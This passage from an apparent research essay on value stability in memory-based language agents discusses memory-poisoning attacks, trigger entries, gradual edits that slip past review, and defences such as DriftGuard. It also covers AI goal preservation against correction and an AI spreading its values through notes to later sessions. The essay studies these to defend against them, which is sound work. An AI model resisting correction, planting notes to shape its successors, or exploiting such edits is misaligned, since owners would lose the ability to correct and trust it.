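If the restored agent keeps paying invoices on sight, that alone is poor evidence that the edit gave it a goal. The private codes in Saleh and colleagues' experiment survived deletion in about two thirds of cases, and a code isn't something an agent pursues. An agent could also pursue fast payment in many inventive ways for a day, then lose the goal completely that night when the owner replaces the line. Hysteresis partly measures how far an edit's effects have spread through the store, which is separate from whether the edit changed what the agent was trying to achieve.

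If the agent's weights are fixed, every lasting change inside it is a change to its record, and some entries may play the role of goals, so a change to the record may also be a change to the agent's goals. If the agent still behaves differently after the owner has corrected the purpose line, it is useful to find out which of the remaining entries are responsible. Records of past payments could sustain a habit of skipping the check, and the lesson about delays could sustain a belief that checking isn't worth the trouble. A sentence such as "What matters most to me is that suppliers are paid quickly" could preserve the planted goal itself.

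The same uncertainty affects Tallam's result. The trait score of 5.4 is consistent with three explanations for the restored agent's brisk answers. Its memories may have led it to believe that its users wanted them, it may have been imitating its earlier answers, or it may have come to value decisiveness for its own sake. If the first explanation is correct, credibly telling the agent that the current user wants a careful answer should bring back its caution.

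Suppose the bookkeeping agent goes further and writes the planted purpose back into its files. It could be defending its goal, but error reproduction could have the same result, since an agent that reviews a year of rapid payments might reasonably infer that rapid payment is its job. To distinguish the two, the owner could explain that an intruder wrote the line and that the year's records reflect it. An agent that had only drawn the wrong conclusion should then leave the original purpose in place. If the agent accepted the explanation and still restored the planted line, or found other ways to favor fast payments over accurate ones, that would be much better evidence that its goal had changed. Neither Tallam nor Wang and colleagues ran such a test.

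## What value stability means when the store can be edited

Value stability is the persistence of an agent's values through resets, new experience and edits. An agent that kept restoring the intruder's purpose line would have stable values, but not the ones its owner wants. Anyone protecting an agent's values therefore has to decide what should stay the same, and value stability could mean any of three things.

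- **Textual stability** means that the stored words stating the agent's values stay the same.
- **Dispositional stability** means that the agent keeps acting in much the same way across a wide range of situations. As the store M changes, the probabilities π_θ(a | I, o, Retrieve(M, o)) stay roughly constant for most observations o.
- **Reflective stability** means that the agent would choose to keep its goals if it considered them carefully, with accurate information and a real opportunity to change them.

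### One kind of stability without the others

Suppose the bookkeeping agent's owner locks the file that contains the line "Your purpose is to keep the firm's accounts accurate." Over the next year, the agent's memory fills with records of quick approvals and complaints about late payment. Although the locked line stays the same, the agent stops opening purchase orders, and when the owner asks it to review its purpose, it recommends replacing accuracy with speed.

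An agent's dispositions can also persist when its stated purpose changes. An intruder might replace the purpose line in the memory file of an agent trained to be very careful with money. The agent still checks every invoice, whatever the file contains. But if the owner asks it to review its goals, it reads the new line, finds it reasonable and recommends giving up accuracy.

In a third firm, new software starts matching invoices with purchase orders and reports only the mismatches. The agent deletes its rule about opening every purchase order, rewrites its purpose line to mention mismatches and changes its routine. It makes these changes because it still wants accurate accounts, a goal it would keep on reflection. This agent has the best claim to have kept its values, although someone who tracked only its files and routine would miss that continuity.

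### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) makes the best-known argument for expecting reflective stability. It concludes that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, explains the reasoning. An agent chooses actions for their expected effect on its present goals. Changing those goals is also an action, with unusually large effects because it alters everything the agent does afterwards. If an arsonist suggests that a book-loving agent change its goal to burning books, the agent should refuse, judging by its present goal, because accepting would make it work against that goal from then on.

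Omohundro allows three exceptions, which arise because the agent has to store its goals somewhere. The first is an obscure case in which the goal refers to the stored utility function itself. Second, an agent short of storage might delete parts of its goals that it doesn't expect to need. Omohundro considers this unlikely, but an agent that shortens its own files to fit a context limit faces a similar choice. Third, an agent might add a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it and show this to others as a deterrent. An agent with a public self-description file could do that by adding a sentence to the file.

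*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) also describes bargaining under pressure. A chess robot would normally resist taking up checkers, because it would then play less chess. But a system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and one that faced destruction might accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In one of their models, the agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and also the utility function it will use from the next step on. What they call a realistic agent values an action a after history h as

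Q(ha) = E[u_t(hae) + γV_t^π′(hae)]

Here e is what the agent observes next, u_t is its present utility function, and π′ is the policy it will follow after any change. V_t^π′ is the value of what comes later under that policy, still measured by u_t, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A hedonistic agent instead evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy, even after a change.

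For example, someone might suggest that the bookkeeping agent adopt the purpose "Any state of the accounts is fine." Each day's accounts would score 0.8 for accuracy if the agent kept its present goal and 0.5 if it stopped caring about accuracy. Under the new purpose, every day would score 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a constant daily score s adds up to s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of adopting the new purpose | Choice |
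|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Adopts it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 5 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of the result in each row. The proof for the realistic agent works by contradiction. Suppose the agent starts with the best policy by its own utility function, then switches to one that would act worse after some possible observation. The switch would lower the agent's expected utility, so switching could not have been the best choice. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

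### What changes when the agent resets

Everitt and colleagues explicitly limit the theorem to changes that the agent makes itself. It therefore doesn't cover edits by an intruder, who can change a memory store between sessions, when the agent isn't running and can't refuse.

Even an agent that reasons exactly as Omohundro describes has only a limited defense against changes to its goals. If someone proposes a new purpose, such as fast payment, during Monday's session, the agent can judge it by its present goals and decline to write it down. But if someone adds it to the agent's memory that night, the agent reads it on Tuesday as its own purpose. Its goals may now include fast payment, so the same reasoning that would have led it to reject the change on Monday gives it a reason to defend the change. The owner can also correct the memory overnight in the same way, so resets make an agent easier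 to correct as well as easier to corrupt.

A realistic agent also has to know how each change will affect its later behavior. Language agents often seem closer to ignorant agents. When the bookkeeping agent writes that purchase orders cause delays, it may consider whether this is true but not how it will act after reading the sentence every morning for a year. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after distilling strategies from ordinary work, although nobody had proposed that change to it.

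Small edits can also get past an agent that does consider their effects. In the earlier example, the bookkeeping agent gives a missed error a weight of 100 and a delay a weight of 2. At an error rate of 5%, checking an invoice is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Suppose someone lowers the weight on errors by 10% every week. After eight edits it is about 43, and the agent still checks, because 5% of 43 is 2.15, which is more than 2. The ninth edit lowers it to about 39, and the agent stops checking, because 5% of 39 is less than 2.

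If the agent had reviewed each edit at that error rate, it would have found that the first eight changed none of its decisions. The ninth would cause a loss of only 0.15 per invoice by its weights at the time, but a loss of 3, about twenty times as much, by its original weights. An ideal realistic agent would refuse the first edit, because it would foresee that each edit makes the next one easier to accept. An agent with less foresight could compare every proposal with its original purpose instead of the latest version, if someone has kept the original safe.

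### Reflection could make values more coherent

An agent can preserve its goals only if they are definite. Herd considers agents whose values start out vague or partly in conflict. Such an agent might reflect on its values, store its conclusions and gradually settle into a more coherent set, which Herd calls value crystallization. The process could continue until the agent reaches reflective stability. On this view, memory may give an agent stable values that it didn't have at the start.

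For example, the bookkeeping agent may value both accuracy and promptness but have no rule for choosing between them. Without memory, it might resolve the same conflict differently on different days. With a memory store, it could write, "Delay a payment only if the possible error is larger than the late fee," and apply that rule from then on. A planted entry that favored speed regardless of errors would then be easier to notice because it would contradict a stated rule.

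Omohundro gives a reason to expect some pressure in this direction. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending time and energy without ending up better off. An agent that found circular preferences like these in its own records would have reason to correct them.

But coherent values aren't necessarily good ones. Herd thinks crystallization could help or harm, and that the result might depend heavily on the path the agent takes. If the bookkeeping agent's first hard cases are small, overdue invoices, it may put promptness first and treat that as a precedent, but if its first hard case is a large fraud, it may put accuracy first. Two copies with the same weights could settle on opposite priorities and each endorse its own. An owner who wanted to change the outcome would have to act early, since an agent with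 settled goals has more reason to resist.

The evidence for crystallization is still thin. Herd points to reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model, perhaps helped by its memory feature, claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but calls such signals noisy and did not try to reproduce them. As a better test, Herd suggests giving agents memory, letting them form beliefs in text-based virtual worlds and seeing how their values change. The agents wouldn't have to be good at practical work for this.

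### Values that lead to notes

Processes other than reflection could also decide which values last. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that some values are especially likely to spread from session to session. An agent that cares about having long-term influence has a reason to use memory to make later sessions share its values, while an agent that cares only about its current task does not.

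The post gives the example of an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing lasting about this, but now and then it writes a prominent note that makes later sessions more likely to care about the issue. Eventually the rare concern becomes common and powerful. The spread could be gradual or sudden, and the AI might not intend it.

Even a value that rarely comes up can lead to a note over many sessions. If it comes up in 1% of sessions and always leads to a note when it does, the chance of at least one note after 250 sessions is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. A value that comes up in 20% of sessions won't spread this way if it never leads to a note.

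The note then has to reach a later session and influence it. Das and colleagues showed that a later session can take up a goal left in memory, but many agents might ignore or delete the note. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples yet. Good values could spread in the same way, since an agent strongly committed to honesty could leave reminders to be honest.

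### A study that found little drift

An agent's values may hardly change over a handful of ordinary conversations. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 simulated people from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each agent had a personal background, a style of arguing and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which emphasize security, to self-expression.

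The agents talked in pairs about subjects such as retirement ages and automated recruitment, for about six conversations each. After each conversation, the system stored a summary that included the conversation's estimated effect on the agent's values, and later prompts contained these summaries. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each agent expressed. An agent counted as having drifted if its position over its whole history differed from its position in its first two conversations. The strict scoring rule required an agent to lean clearly towards its assigned values, while the lenient one also accepted a balanced position.

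| Model | Expressed its assigned values at the start (strict) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

By the strict rule, more than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values from the start. Low drift in these agents means that some other values persisted. Those values may well have come from the weights, which would explain their stability, because the weights never changed.

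The population as a whole ended up far from its assigned values. Profiles combining traditional and survival values made up 10.3% of those assigned but 18.4% to 39.2% of the final ones, depending on the model. Measured drift was so small that most of this gap must have existed by the end of the first two conversations.

The method also favored stability, because an agent's whole history included its two baseline conversations, which made up about a third of the average total. Atif and colleagues measured the values agents expressed in discussion, which are one part of an agent's disposition. They didn't test what the agents would do when acting on a value meant giving something up, or whether they would endorse their values on reflection. Nobody planted entries or rewarded the agents for changing. The study is therefore good evidence that a few ordinary arguments, stored as summaries, rarely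 change the values an agent expresses, but it is little evidence that those values would withstand deliberate edits or a year of biased feedback.

When the researchers removed the background details from a sample of 82 agents and left only the assigned values, the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed those values rose to 71%. Extra detail about a character in a self-description file may therefore weaken the values stated there.

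### Protecting values while the agent learns

An owner could make the purpose line and the self-description file read-only. Wilson and colleagues did this with SOUL.md in their Moltbook study, but they had no comparison group that could edit the file, so they couldn't measure the benefit. A lock guarantees only that the text stays the same. In Tallam's experiment, the agent's answers stayed brisk even after Tallam restored the original description. A lock also protects any line that an intruder added before the owner locked the file.

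#### Reviewing new entries

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes checking each new entry against a protected set of core facts and rejecting any entry that contradicts them. The system would also keep a permanent log of raw observations and periodically use it to correct the working memory.

According to the paper, correcting the memory at regular intervals would limit drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates could reach Tε. If the system corrects its memory every N updates, the error can build up only to about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.0001, 5,000 updates could add an error of 0.5, but correction every 50 updates would limit the build-up between corrections to 0.005.

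This result assumes that the correction reliably restores the memory to near the truth, which is the difficult part. A log of a year's unchecked payments is accurate, so rebuilding the memory from it would preserve the bad habit. The check for contradictions can also miss bad edits, because twenty planted approvals contradict nothing, and "Missed errors matter little here" doesn't strictly contradict a purpose of keeping accurate accounts.

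A stricter check would catch more drift but would also block useful updates. The paper warns of "knowledge ossification," in which the system rejects a user's new address because it conflicts with the old one. The paper does not settle how to distinguish drift from a legitimate update. It presents a design with testable predictions but no experiments.

#### Running the agent with and without an entry

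A system can judge a memory entry by its effect on the agent rather than by its wording. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pauses a recorded run just before an action and has a language model rewrite one retrieved entry, removing any suspected harmful instruction but keeping the useful facts. It then continues the run with the original entry and with the rewritten one. The comparison shows whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack or a policy violation, or let the agent complete a task it had failed. *DriftGuard* repeats the comparison three times and takes the majority result.

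In one example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. A harmless one looks suspicious by the usual measures, while a routine-looking one causes the agent to send payments to an attacker's address. Only rewriting the routine-looking memory prevents the theft of the user's credentials.

Replaying every entry would be too slow in daily use, so a small trained model predicts the results from what is known before the action. If the predicted risk is high enough, the system rewrites the entry before the agent reads it. This adds about 1.5 seconds per task. The table gives results for one of three sets of test tasks.

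| Planted memory | Attacks that succeeded, without and with DriftGuard | Tasks completed, without and with DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Open instructions to do something else | 46.7%, 5.3% | 47.7%, 77.3% |
| Forged records of past work | 48.3%, 4.2% | 38.3%, 75.1% |
| Entries that stay inactive until a trigger appears | 77.4%, 3.3% | 11.5%, 56.1% |

On the other two sets, attack success fell from between 20% and 36% to about 5% or 6%. These are the strongest results for any of the protections here, but there were some false alarms. In the hardest detection test, where about 4% of entries were harmful, the model detected 55% of the harmful entries when set to flag 10% of the harmless ones. In a store of 1,000 entries, it would catch about 23 of 41 harmful entries and flag about 96 harmless ones. When Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that the system rewrote nearly every entry, the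 agents' task success collapsed.

The researchers acknowledge that changing one entry at a time misses effects that several entries produce together. With the invented values from the log-odds example, 48 planted approvals in the context give the agent a 96.0% chance of skipping the check, and 47 give it a 95.6% chance, so testing each record separately would make all 48 look almost harmless.

DriftGuard also depends on a prior judgment about what counts as harm. This judgment is easy when a memory entry causes the agent to send money to a thief, but much harder when an entry makes the agent slightly more concerned about suppliers, because someone first has to decide whether that change is an improvement.

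#### Reminding the agent that memories are only references

As a simpler measure, Shao and colleagues told agents that the memories were "for reference only" and that they had to decide independently in the current context.

| Result | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for malicious code that the agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Requests that led to a successful attack | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
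| Unsafe choices in the cases with past ratings | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Ordinary software problems solved | 46.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Refusals had fallen by 45 percentage points, and the reminder recovered 12.5 of them, or about 28%. It removed the same proportion of the unsafe choices in the ratings cases. It did not measurably worsen results on the 50 software problems. Shao and colleagues conclude that the reminder treats the symptoms, not the cause, and they suggest training models to learn from memories while resisting their bad influence. Dabas and colleagues also got only partial protection when they told a model to ignore irrelevant notes about its user.

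Telling an agent not to rely on its memory store rests on the assumption that its good values are somewhere else. If the store also holds the agent's commitment to accuracy, the instruction could weaken that commitment too.

### Beliefs and values in the same sentences

All these measures would work better if an agent's values were stored separately from its factual beliefs, because the owner could then lock the values and still let the agent learn facts freely. But many entries affect both. "Late payment could bankrupt our smallest suppliers" is a factual claim and may be true, yet it could make the agent favor promptness more strongly than a new purpose line would.

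As with copy B, an agent may take "Missed errors matter little here" either as information about the owner or as a new priority of its own, and a filter that examines only the text can't be used to determine which. Skills and worked examples are even harder to sort because their priorities can be implicit in the order of steps, as in a routine that pays first and checks later.

Herd compares two beliefs an agent might learn on the job: that certain reports belong in a particular folder, and that AI agents are a type of person. The second belief could change whom the agent's values cover. Herd would like to prevent learning that changes an agent's values but doubts that developers can neatly separate it from the learning that makes memory useful.

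### The price of complete protection

Strict dispositional stability rules out learning. If no new entry could change π_θ(a | I, o, Retrieve(M, o)) for any observation o, the agent would act the same with or without the entry, so storing it would be pointless.

Completely protecting an agent's goals has a different drawback. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. They describe a similar problem with agents that are supposed to learn their values over time. Such an agent's future values look mistaken by the standard of its present ones, so it has an incentive to modify itself to stop learning them.

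The bookkeeping agent's original purpose could be wrong in this way. If it cared only about accurate accounts, it might withhold a small supplier's payment for months over a discrepancy of a few cents. Its values would be stable in all three senses, but the owner would have good reason to change them.

Moral learning often starts with a fact. In Herd's example, a child becomes vegetarian after learning where meat comes from. To keep the child's behavior the same, someone would have had to hide the fact or stop the child from acting on it. An agent that discovers one of its routines hurts people is in a similar position, and a system that blocked every resulting change would also block the improvement.

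A more selective approach would be to check whether a change follows from what the agent already valued. The owner could again consult a copy with an earlier store, this time giving it the new evidence but not the new conclusion. If the copy decides that small suppliers deserve faster payment, the change probably came from its existing values and the facts. If it decides this only after reading an entry with an instruction to care more about suppliers, the entry probably changed its values.

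This test would catch some planted goals without preventing the agent from learning. But whoever selects the evidence can influence the answer, and so can the order in which the copy reads it. The copy may also have the flaw that the owner wants to correct, and could therefore reject an improvement. The owner therefore needs the power to overrule the copy, and an intruder who gained the owner's access would have the same power.
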